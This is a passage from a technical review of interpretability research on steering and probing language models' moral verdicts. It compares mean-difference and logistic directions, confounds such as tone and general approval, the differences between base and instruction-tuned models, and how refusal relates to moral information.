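Herbster and colleagues suggest that the directions separate when the classes overlap, because the classifier then has to turn to get more examples right. The equation for a logistic probe with a penalty shows how this works. At the minimum of the loss, the weights satisfy

λw = Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i

where y_i is the label of example i, p_i is the probe's probability for it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the probe has an offset without a penalty, the terms (y_i − p_i) also sum to zero. The logistic direction is therefore a difference between two class averages, but weighted ones, in which the examples that the probe gets most wrong count most. It stays close to the ordinary mean difference unless some examples are much harder than others.

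This fits the high cosines for compassion. Averaging over whole responses evens out differences between tokens, and the compassionate and dismissive responses hardly overlapped.

An independent researcher reports in an online forum post that a logistic probe's direction steered better than both the mean difference and the best linear discriminant, the opposite of what most of the other experiments found. The experiment was small, but it is closer to moral judgment than the others. The researcher wrote 135 pairs of kinder and less kind replies, covering 15 values such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and fitted the probe to OLMo-3-32B's activations at the last token. The probe's direction ranked the kind version higher in all six further test pairs, which were equally assertive but differed in kindness or cruelty ("treat everyone with respect" against "humiliate everyone publicly").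 Its cosine with each of the other two directions was only 0.40 to 0.44, an angle of about 65 degrees.

The post gives no figures for how much better it steered, and the author hadn't finished collecting human ratings of the steered text. The post is weak evidence about moral steering in general, but its logistic direction worked despite pointing well away from the mean difference, so a large angle between the two isn't enough to predict failure.

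The penalty could also explain some of the disagreement, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. If all activations grow by a factor of s, the penalty has to grow by a factor of s² to have the same effect on the direction. The same penalty could therefore keep a probe close to the mean difference in Llama and have almost no effect in Gemma, unless the researcher standardises the activations first.

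The experiments also used pushes of different strengths. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions using pushes of roughly a tenth of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen, and a hundredth in Gemma, while the forum experiment used pushes of half to all of the activation's length. The direction that works best for a small push need not work best for one that large. The layer also mattered in the forum experiment. The probe separated new pairs perfectly at all five layers tested, but steering worked cleanly only at layer 24 of 64 and did almost nothing at layers 40 and 48.

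### Averages hide texts that move the wrong way

All these comparisons rank directions by their average effect, which can hide large differences between texts. Im and Li separated out the questions where the model already favoured the target answer. On these questions, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points for all seven behaviours, while steering with the classifier vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference still had the better average because it helped so much on the other questions.

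This is less surprising given that the theorem only covers shifting negative examples to where the positive ones are. The same shift pushes an example that is already there too far. The classifier vector was shorter and so could do less harm, which means the difference in results may again be partly due to length. With moral verdicts, steering could raise a model's approval of harmless acts on average while lowering it for the acts the model already approved of most.

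If the logit gap between verdicts were a linear function of the activation, adding the same steering vector would change the gap by the same amount for every text. When adding the vector raises the gap for some texts and lowers it for others, the later layers must be responding nonlinearly.

Braun studied what predicts this kind of unreliability by steering Llama 2-7B-Chat with mean differences for 36 assistant behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the training pairs' differences pointed in similar directions. In the earlier toy example, the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each has a cosine of only 0.32 with their mean, so the mean describes neither pair well. If the differences were (3, 1) and (3, −1), the cosine would be 0.95. Steering was also more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples separated well along the mean difference.

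Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. Switching from the mean difference to a logistic direction wouldn't solve that, because steering with either one adds the same vector to every text. The mean difference also depends on the training prompts. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, and the vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well.

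## When a mean-difference direction changes a moral verdict, what has it changed?

Braun's very different vectors steered about equally well, so successful steering doesn't show what a vector contains. Adding the "acceptable minus unacceptable" vector may change a moral verdict by changing something that isn't specifically moral. In the most careful tests so far, most of the effect looks like a general shift towards approval, although a control in one study suggests otherwise.

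### Three other explanations

Suppose that adding the mean difference makes a model more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether mocking a crying child was justified. This may have changed the model's moral assessment of the act, but it may also have made the model more favourable about everything. Descriptions of acceptable acts tend to use more pleasant words, such as "comforting", so the mean difference may have added that pleasant tone. Or it may only have raised the logit of "Yes".

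Asking the model other questions would distinguish these explanations. If adding the direction only makes the model more likely to say "Yes", it will also produce more "Yes" answers to "Was this wrong?", whereas a more lenient moral judgment will produce fewer. If it makes the model more approving in general, the model will also rate non-moral things, such as a harvest, more favourably. An effect of tone will show up in cases where the wording and the verdict differ, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child", which sounds grim but may well be justified.

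Comparing a direction with random ones doesn't show what it changed, because a direction for pleasant tone would also pass that test. Wu and Shi's motive vectors did far better than random ones, but their effect came largely from valence. A stricter control compares the vector with a second meaningful direction, or tests it on a second kind of judgment that it shouldn't change.

### Judging an insult, a tent and a harvest

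Liga and colleagues included other kinds of judgment in their 227 pairs of phrases. Of these pairs, 80 are moral. Another 107, which they call normative, concern conduct judged by a different standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). The other 40 are descriptive and don't involve conduct, such as the harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Annotators rated how much the difference within each pair was a moral one, from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the normative ones 0.2.

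Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters completed each phrase, followed either by "is morally" or just by "is". From the activations at the last token, the researchers computed two mean differences:

stance = average of acceptable versions − average of unacceptable versions

category = average of moral phrases − average of normative phrases

The stance direction pools moral and normative pairs. The category direction does not depend on which version is better, so comforting and mocking both count as moral phrases. Each direction was computed on half of the pairs, then added to the other half and to all the descriptive pairs, with either sign and at up to twice its length.

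They called a direction steerable if adding it once and subtracting it once moved the score in opposite directions, each time by at least 10% of the difference between the model's scores for the pair's two versions. If comforting scores 0.6 and mocking scores −0.2, each step has to move the score by at least 0.08. They called a direction shared if it was steerable with the same sign for moral, normative and descriptive pairs.

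The stance direction was shared in all 14 models, with and without the word "morally". Stance directions computed from moral pairs alone and from normative pairs alone had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other. Three quarters of the way through the network, one step along the stance direction typically raised the score by 70 to 150% of the gap, about what a linear verdict would give for one full mean difference. But it raised the scores of both versions. The model became more approving of mocking the child, of comforting the child and of the harvest after a drought.

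The category direction carried information about morality. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", one step raised the probability of words such as "morality" and "ethics" by 6 to 39 percentage points in every model. But when the model had to judge the phrase without the word "morally", the same step lowered its score for every kind of pair, by 5 to 51% of the gap. The drop was not consistently larger for moral pairs. The researchers attribute this mostly to tone, since moral phrases tend to be more negative than phrases about tents and parties. If they had steered only moral prompts, they could easily have mistaken the category direction for one that makes a model morally stricter.

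Liga and colleagues also copied the output of single attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions, from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one. An earlier search had picked out ten heads per model that seemed specific to moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral as in normative judgments (a ratio of 1.00 with "morally" and 0.90 without). This suggests that the overlap between kinds of judgment isn't just a side effect of pushing activations to unusual values.

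The experiment is good evidence that the stance direction works through something broader than morality. It is weaker evidence that the direction does more than favor certain answer words. The score covers 28 words, so a push towards one of them can't explain the result, but a push towards positive words as a group could. The models seem close to choosing a word at that depth. In several of them, reversing a direction built only from the answer words, not the pairs, reversed most or all of the gap for all three kinds of judgment.

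Asking a model to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" would distinguish a favourable judgment from a tendency to use favourable words. Liga and colleagues gave the models such a choice, but only to test the attention heads. Removing the ten heads reduced the gap on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but this reduction was larger than for every random set of ten heads in only 6 of the 14 models.

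### Vectors for rival ethical theories

A vector can also represent something about ethics other than what its name suggests. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian deontology and another for act utilitarianism. For a Kantian, an act is right if it follows a principle that everyone could adopt. For an act utilitarian, the right act is the one that leads to the most well-being overall. Xu and Sun gave 64 moral dilemmas to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with an instruction to apply one of the theories. They used the average change in the layer 20 activation from the neutral prompt to the instructed one as that theory's vector.

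Their control for the Kantian vector is the utilitarian vector, and the other way round. Another language model scored each steered response from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and again for utilitarian reasoning. The specificity of the vector for theory t is

Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_r)

where Y_t is the score for theory t, v_t is that theory's vector and v_r is the rival's. If both vectors merely encourage ethical reasoning in general, they change Y_t equally and the specificity is zero. A random vector would not expose this, because it carries no request for ethical reasoning at all.

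Before scoring the test dilemmas, the researchers set the smallest useful specificity, averaged over the two theories, at 1/12, or about 0.083. A pair of vectors fell short if its upper 95% confidence bound was below that. They also checked that a written instruction could separate the theories, because if it couldn't, the scoring might be at fault. As a further check, they built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones in the same way.

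| Model | Written instruction | Theory vectors, main test (upper bound) | Theory vectors, twice natural length | Tone vectors, twice natural length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.02 (0.035) | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.01 (0.028) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.00 (0.012) | 0.05 | 0.28 |

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When OLMo was instructed to reason as a Kantian, the Kantian score rose to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell to 0.00. Using either vector instead barely changed the ordinary answer, and both scores stayed at 0.83. Over all 32 test dilemmas, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in 5% of cases in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 33% in Qwen.

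The geometry explains why. Write the two vectors as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If two framework vectors have equal length and cosine c, the part specific to each, which is half their difference, makes up (1 − c)/2 of its squared length. The cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, so the specific part was only 5 to 8%. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework more than the effect of adding a paragraph of unrelated text. The "Kantian" vector therefore mostly represents the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical theory. Fitting a logistic classifier wouldn't have solved this problem, because the directions it found had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with the mean differences.

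The pushes in the main test were fairly weak, at most a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length. Pushes at twice the natural length moved one model, OLMo, past the useful margin, but both vectors lowered its utilitarian score, the Kantian vector more than the utilitarian one, and its answers deteriorated beyond the limits the researchers had set. The tone vectors, which were much less similar to each other (cosines of 0.2 to 0.5), had distinct effects at twice their natural length in all three models, so the method can detect a specific vector when there is one.

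The theory-specific part of the theory vectors also had an effect. Directions that separated the two theories, scaled to four times their natural length, had 19 to 43% of the effect of a written instruction, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of similar length.

Xu and Sun's control is adequate for their conclusion that the theory vectors are interchangeable. But their scores measure the reasons in a response, not which option the model chose. A second scoring model agreed only weakly with the first on Kantian reasoning (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34), although it put every vector it checked on the same side of the margin.

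### When flipping the moral component improves grammar ratings

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found evidence that models don't judge everything along a single approval direction. If models did, interfering with that direction should damage all their judgments. Cho et al. computed mean-difference vectors for moral value (48 good acts minus 48 bad ones), grammatical value ("I go to the store" against "I goes to the store") and economic value (a Fabergé egg against a plastic Easter egg).

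The tests used 17 sentences about good and bad acts, each with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were barely correlated on these sentences (0.05), while Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Its moral ratings, however, hardly depended on grammar. Prices showed the same one-sided pattern. The model rated an object as less valuable if it appeared in a sentence about a wrong act.

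The researchers then tried to remove the moral vector. Ordinary ablation gave no reliable effect, even on moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

h′ = h − 2(v·h)v

The intervention reverses the sign of a component, turning +3 into −3, whereas ordinary ablation would set it to 0. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

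A push towards high or low numbers would not easily explain this result, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. The result also counts against the idea that the moral vector is the model's general direction for "good". If the model used that direction to judge grammar, flipping the component should have made the grammar ratings worse.

But double ablation doesn't remove moral information, and the improvement could come from two errors cancelling. Suppose the model's grammar rating is G + M, where G is the true grammatical quality and M is an unwanted moral contribution, half from the component along v and half from other directions. Ordinary ablation removes the first half and leaves G + M/2. Double ablation reverses the first half to −M/2, which cancels the other half and leaves G.

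The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of tone. The good and bad acts used to build the moral vector tell very different stories. One good act is smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and one bad act is detonating a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. The vector could therefore encode unpleasantness as well as wrongness, and either could have distorted the grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues did check whether the models were just reacting to unusual text, by matching the sentences for the probability the model assigned them. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40.

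### A past good deed, and a question about rules

The best evidence for a more specifically moral direction comes from *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026). In one of its prompts, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before the choice, the prompt mentions a good, neutral or bad deed that Alex once did, unrelated to the money. The paper's direction is the average activation when the deed is good minus the average when it is neutral. The decision, options and instructions are the same in both cases.

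They also rotated the answer labels, so that each label stood for each option once, and averaged the results. Suppose the options start out equally likely and a push merely raises the logit of label C by 1. The probability of returning everything is then 0.58 when C stands for that option and 0.21 in each of the other two rotations. The average is one third, the same as before the push. General approval can't easily explain a change either, because it would apply to all three options.

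To test whether their moral direction captured only a pleasant tone, the researchers compared it with a direction from histories that were favourable but had nothing to do with morality. If the moral direction had contained only pleasantness, the non-moral one should have worked as well. Adding and subtracting the moral direction had opposite effects on the choice, and stronger pushes had larger effects. These effects were larger than those of the non-moral direction, and larger than those of writing a good or bad history into the prompt.

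The way the researchers chose the direction weakens this comparison. They searched nearly every layer and two token positions for the best direction, and one of their three criteria was that a favourable non-moral history should have less effect than a moral one. They used separate decisions for the search and the final test, so the advantage is probably not luck, but it may hold only at the layer they picked. They also added the direction at every position in the prompt, so it may have changed how the model processed the options as well as what it encoded about Alex's past. Finally, the experiment measured Alex's choice about the money rather than a verdict on anyone's conduct.

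Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction that tracks whether a moral question asks if an act is acceptable given a social rule or given its effects on those involved. The direction came from logistic regression on standardised activations, not from a mean difference. Unlike Wu and Shi's whistleblower probe, which was built in a similar way, this direction did shift the verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding it at about a tenth of the activation's length changed the log-odds of an approving answer by 1.7 on average. Two random vectors changed the log-odds by 0.78 and 0.64, and Shi puts the direction's effect at about 2.3 times that of the random vectors.

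Two random vectors are very few for a comparison. When Liga and colleagues compared an early version of their stance direction with 20 random ones in a small Llama model, the random directions had on average a quarter of the stance direction's effect, but the strongest had almost three quarters. Even if Shi's direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions, that wouldn't show that it works through rules and consequences.

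A change in the model's general tendency to approve remains a serious alternative explanation. Shi reports that steering one way along the direction made the model's answers more approving on all four kinds of question, and suggests that training has linked rules with permissive answers. The sign of the effect is also uncertain. For rule-framed questions about permitted acts, the main results show a rise of 2.0, but a comparison of layers shows a fall of 1.1 at the same layer and strength.

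Shi argues that the push does not just raise approval in general, using ten scenarios where the rule-framed and consequence-framed questions have opposite correct answers. The push corrected three of the ten rule-framed answers and changed none of the consequence-framed ones. But the log-odds of approval rose by 2.6 on the consequence-framed questions too. The model's answers to those questions may have started further from the point where they would flip, in which case a uniform push towards "acceptable" would have produced the same pattern.

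### What better pairs can remove

A mean difference contains every feature whose average differs between the two sets of texts. Suppose that an activation is a sum of features, with x_k the amount of feature k and u_k its direction. The mean difference and its effect on a linear verdict with gradient g are then

d = Σ Δx_k u_k and g·d = Σ Δx_k (g·u_k)

where Δx_k is the difference in the average amount of feature k. A steering experiment measures only the total. If acceptable texts have 2 more units of acceptability and 3 more units of pleasant tone, and the verdict rises by 0.1 per unit of acceptability and 0.4 per unit of tone, the total is 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. Tone accounts for 86% of it, although the researcher labelled the texts by acceptability.

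Re-pairing the existing texts leaves the mean difference unchanged, so the texts themselves have to change. One solution is to describe both acceptable and unacceptable acts in both pleasant and grim words, and average the two differences:

d = ½[(acceptable, pleasant − unacceptable, pleasant) + (acceptable, grim − unacceptable, grim)]

Tone then cancels out of the mean difference, as long as its effect on the activation is the same for every act. Shi's framings aren't balanced this way within each benchmark, so the resulting direction may partly reflect which benchmark a question came from.

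A second subtraction can remove general approval. Take the stance direction from moral pairs and subtract the one from normative pairs:

d = (moral acceptable − moral unacceptable) − (normative acceptable − normative unacceptable)

Subtracting one stance direction from the other removes whatever moral approval has in common with approval of prudence or good manners. The result differs from Liga and colleagues' category direction, which averages over both versions and so keeps the grim tone of moral topics. The remaining difference would probably be small. If the two stance directions have equal length, their cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 mean that only 3 to 14% of each one's squared length is specific to its own kind of judgment. The subtraction also doesn't cancel the sampling noise in the four averages, so a reliable estimate would require many more texts than an ordinary mean difference does.

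Liga and colleagues wrote some texts that would suit this purpose, though they used them to test other parts of the models rather than to steer. In one set, two pairs share a scenario and differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the main pairs scored the moral version as more moral in about 90% of these cases, so the models' information about what is moral goes beyond topic. In another set, the two versions of a pair differ only in a neutral word such as "with" or "without", so the tone of the edited word can't distinguish them.

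Even pairs like these can't fully separate wrongness from unpleasantness. Mocking a crying child is unpleasant to read about partly because it hurts the child, and that hurt is also much of why it is wrong. Pairs that held the harm constant would remove some of the moral difference along with the difference in unpleasantness.

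## Can a model hold moral information that its verdicts do not use?

Pushing along a probe direction can fail to change a verdict for two reasons. The model may use the moral information along a different direction from the probe's, a mismatch that uneven spread and poor fitting produce. Or the verdict may not depend on that information, in which case no choice of direction will help.

Improving the direction can help distinguish between two explanations: the probe found the wrong direction, or the verdict doesn't use the information. If the probe found the wrong direction, a better one at the same layer and token will change the verdict. The most complete version of this test copies the whole activation from the run on "comforting" into the run on "mocking", which transfers the information regardless of which direction encodes it. If the verdict doesn't use the information, copying the activation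 won't change the verdict, unless the two texts also differ in something the verdict does use. A null result applies only to the layer and token tested.

A study of dates gives a clear case of a probe finding the wrong directions. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. A probe on an early layer predicted the day of the year almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), but removing its directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing random ones. Removing four directions that a search had selected for their effect on the answers cut accuracy from 42% to zero, and did about a thirteenth as much damage on prompts unrelated to calendars. So the layer did hold something that the answers depended on, and the probe had missed it.

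### One hundred dilemmas, before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop submission by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, makes the most direct claim that a model can hold moral information without using it. It compares the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which was trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, with the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer questions and follow requests.

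The researchers took 50 dilemmas from the manga *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, then wrote a sympathetic and a condemning version of each. In one dilemma, a servant named Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty, while the condemning version describes a family that used a man who could neither understand nor refuse. The verdict is again the Yes-minus-No logit gap when the model judges whether the actions were justified. The researchers trained penalised logistic probes on standardised activations and tested them on dilemmas left out of training.

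| Measurement | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average verdict gap, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for that average | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version got the higher verdict | 51% | 83% |

A few dilemmas with extreme shifts raise the average to 12.18 logits. The median shift was 6.83 logits, which still multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 900. In the base model, the average shift was indistinguishable from zero.

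A badly chosen direction can't explain the base model's result, because the researchers changed the whole text, and with it the activations at every layer, without using a direction. If the verdict were linear in the activations, adding the mean difference between the two sets of activations would also shift it by exactly 0.04, the average shift from changing the text. The paper's "framing direction" is a mean difference, so it avoids the problems with classifier weights.

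The width of the interval implies that the base model's verdict typically shifted by about 0.6 logits on a single dilemma, upwards about as often as downwards, so the shifts mostly cancel out in the average. The text did affect the verdict, but not consistently in favour of the sympathetic version.

### How the framing reaches the tuned model's verdict

Konrad and colleagues traced the effect in several ways, beginning with a cosine. A model computes each word's logit by multiplying its final activation, after rescaling, by a set of output weights for that word. The difference between the weights for "Yes" and "No" is therefore the direction that raises the verdict at the very end of the network. The alignment cosine at layer ℓ compares the framing direction with it:

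ρ(ℓ) = cos(μ_sympathetic − μ_condemning, W_Yes − W_No)

In the tuned model this cosine stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 and then fell. In the base model it was 0.04 at layer 25 and did not exceed about 0.05 at any of the 34 layers. The paper concludes that instruction tuning connected an existing representation to the verdict.

Next, the researchers copied the whole activation at the last token from one version of a dilemma into the other. They tested only the tuned model, on the 83 dilemmas where its two verdicts differed by at least 2 logits. At layer 20, copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one produced 89% of the natural difference in verdicts, while copying the other way produced 52%. The researchers link this asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn, since its average verdict was about −12 on the condemning versions but only +0.1 on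 the sympathetic ones.

The researchers also looked for attention heads whose output differed between the versions along the Yes-minus-No direction. Replacing the output of the top ten heads with its average over all texts cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Replacing ten random heads had almost no effect. The researchers selected and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas. Liga and colleagues found that this practice makes components look more specific than they are, so 59% may be somewhat too high. But the gap between the top ten heads and random ones is far too large to be explained by the reuse of dilemmas alone.

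Finally, they computed the framing difference for each dilemma and took the four directions along which these differences varied most. The table shows how much of the shift disappeared when they removed various parts of the activation.

| Layer | Yes-minus-No direction only | Four framing directions | The four, made perpendicular to Yes-minus-No | Most damaging of 20 random sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
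| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, most of the effect depended on activations at right angles to the output direction, which later layers turned into a verdict. The tuned model clearly used the framing information at that layer, although the alignment cosine was below 0.05.

Even in a model that uses the framing, steering along a single mean difference may not work well. An earlier project, *Shingeki no Features*, tested Gemma 3 4B on forty of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas and also found that the framing had a large effect on the verdict. Steering along the mean framing direction reproduced less than 5% of that effect. The project's explanation is that the effect depends on many directions, but a push that was too small or at the wrong layer would have given the same result.

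### Does the base model really ignore the framing?

The cosine is weak evidence that it does. It compares a direction at layer 25 with the output weights and ignores the nine layers in between, and the results at the tuned model's layer 20 show how misleading that can be. The cosine also does not predict the size of the effect across tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B reached a cosine of 0.25, not far below Gemma-3-4B's 0.31, but its verdicts shifted by only 3.6 logits.

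A small cosine also has to be compared with chance, which is about 0.02 in Gemma-3-4B's 2,560 dimensions. Fadnavis and colleagues calculated an average angle of 88.3 degrees between random planes in 2,304 dimensions, and their date probe was at almost exactly that angle to the directions the model needed. Chance cosines can be larger in real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) drew random directions to match the covariance of OLMo-3 7B's activations and found cosines of up to 0.07 in 95% of cases. The base model's cosine of 0.04 may therefore be due to chance. The paper's headline ratio, an alignment "8.4 times" larger after tuning, divides by that number, and would have been about 15 if the base cosine had been 0.02.

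Tuning seems to increase this kind of alignment more generally. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which studied how models choose software tools, found that steering directions at the final layer used for steering aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly with the output weights in tuned models than in base models. This alignment didn't explain the directions at earlier layers.

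The verdict shift of 0.04 is better evidence, but only if the base model was answering the question. A base model continues text, so after a long story and a question, any preference for "Yes" or "No" may have nothing to do with the story. *Decoded but Unused* doesn't report whether the base model's answers depended on what was asked, even for an easy factual question or an act that everyone would condemn. If they didn't, the null result is weak evidence about moral information in particular.

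Base models can give moral verdicts when the prompt suits them. Half of the 14 models that Liga and colleagues tested were base models, which could give their verdicts by completing a phrase. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, every model tended to score acceptable acts above unacceptable ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.73. The pattern of effects across attention heads was also much the same before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. It's therefore unlikely that base models in general store moral information without using it, although Gemma-3-4B wasn't among the models tested, and telling a good act from a bad one is easier than responding to a sympathetic account of the same events.

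The base model's results may also reflect a loading fault. Konrad and colleagues warn that a common way of loading Gemma-3 silently gives the model random output weights, which makes the alignment cosine look like noise at every layer, as it does in the base model. The researchers say they loaded all their models in a way that avoids this fault. Checking whether the base model continues ordinary text sensibly would show whether it loaded correctly.

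It's also unclear what the probe detected in the base model. The two versions of a dilemma use different words and sometimes report different facts. The condemning version of one *Attack on Titan* dilemma is narrated by a refugee boy whom the attack kills, while the sympathetic version mentions that every other nation had agreed to exterminate the attacker's people. In the Hodor dilemma, the act being judged also changes, from a servant's sacrifice to his masters' treatment of him. A probe could classify such texts by vocabulary. In *Shingeki no Features*, probe accuracy peaked at 80% after controls for writing style. The tuned model's shift persisted in ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary (10.8 logits), but the paper doesn't report an equivalent test of the base model.

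A stronger test would add a direction from the base model to the tuned model. Konrad and colleagues don't compare directions across the two models because separately trained models can have arbitrarily rotated coordinates. That matters less here, since a tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a set of moral directions through the training of OLMo-3. After instruction tuning, the directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with their earlier versions.

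In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on backtracking, where a model interrupts its reasoning with words like "Wait". They computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B while it processed another model's reasoning. Adding the vector to a version of Llama trained to reason made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model didn't. The vector also didn't point towards the output weights for "wait", so later layers must have produced the effect. This is good evidence that training can put an existing representation to a new use, which is what *Decoded but Unused* proposes for moral framing.

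### What a refusal depends on

The same information can affect one kind of answer and hardly affect another. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral judgments with refusals in OLMo-3 7B, using 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as asking for help to embezzle an employer's money or to manage it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests in each pair and measured how far this moved the model towards refusing and towards disapproving. Both measurements were positions along mean-difference directions just before the reply.

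He then repeated the swap using only the first k of a set of moral directions, which came from contrasts between morally loaded and neutral texts. The transfer coefficient is the share of the full swap's effect that the restricted swap reproduced:

R(k) = effect of swapping k moral directions / effect of swapping everything

| Number of moral directions, k | Moral judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
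| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the share of the refusal effect it reproduced levelled off at about a quarter. Swapping a single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the refusal effect. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a harm signal that lies mostly outside the 16 moral directions, and hardly at all on the other moral information that the model uses for judgment.

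This design avoids the main weakness of the base-model comparison. The same swaps that moved refusal so little did move judgment, so the moral directions carried information the model could use. But the study measured internal positions, not actual refusals, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests. With 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Harm is also a moral matter, so the result is that refusal draws on a narrow part of morality rather than none of it.

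The finding also doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, and the data were not enough to tell which pattern it followed.

A model's moral verdicts can also make little use of the moral information it holds. Liga and colleagues' models could identify which standard a phrase involved, such as morality, prudence or etiquette, for 81 to 92% of prompts. A linear classifier could recover the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten attention heads that contribute to the same extent whatever the standard. When the researchers removed or altered the direction associated with moral words in eight smaller models, the gap between better and worse moral acts shrank by only 2 to 11% in seven of them. Whether a matter is moral has only a small effect on these verdicts.

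### Paper losses and real ones

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a similar failure outside morality, again using a mean difference. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and fewer once they have sold and the loss is final.

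Walsh and Barkett computed the mean difference in layer 18 activations of Gemma 3 4B between "final" and "still open" prompts. This direction ranked the two versions correctly in 91% of new pairs of the same kind and 81% of pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice. They then added or subtracted it at several strengths at the last token of 648 such prompts, while the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero in every case. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the direction.

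The pushes weren't obviously too small, since the strongest was 150 units and the two versions of a wager prompt differed by an average of 137 units along the direction, assuming both figures use the same scale. Prompts with a larger natural difference along the direction also didn't show a larger difference in wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

So either the wagers don't depend on whether a loss is final, or they depend on it through some other direction, layer or token. Walsh and Barkett favour the explanation that the direction isn't connected to the model's choice of numbers. Copying whole activations between the two versions could have shown whether the layer held anything that affects the wager, but they didn't do this. They also asked the model whether each outcome was final, and it was right only 52% of the time. The strongest pushes each way along the direction moved the share of "final"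 answers from 14% to 20% and 12%. Repeated instructions in some prompts make this check unreliable, but it gives little reason to think the model could use the information even when asked for it directly.

### Four ways to store moral information

When pushing the activations along a direction doesn't change the model's verdict, that result is compatible with several accounts of how the activations store the information. Each account predicts different results at a given layer and token.

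| Account | Push along the mean difference | Removal of that direction | Copying the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | No change | No change | No change |
| Redundant copies | Little change unless it moves several copies | Little change if other copies remain | Full change, if all the copies are there |
| Subspace of several dimensions | Partial change | Partial loss | Full change |
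| Nonlinear code | Raises some verdicts and lowers others | Depends on the text | Full change |

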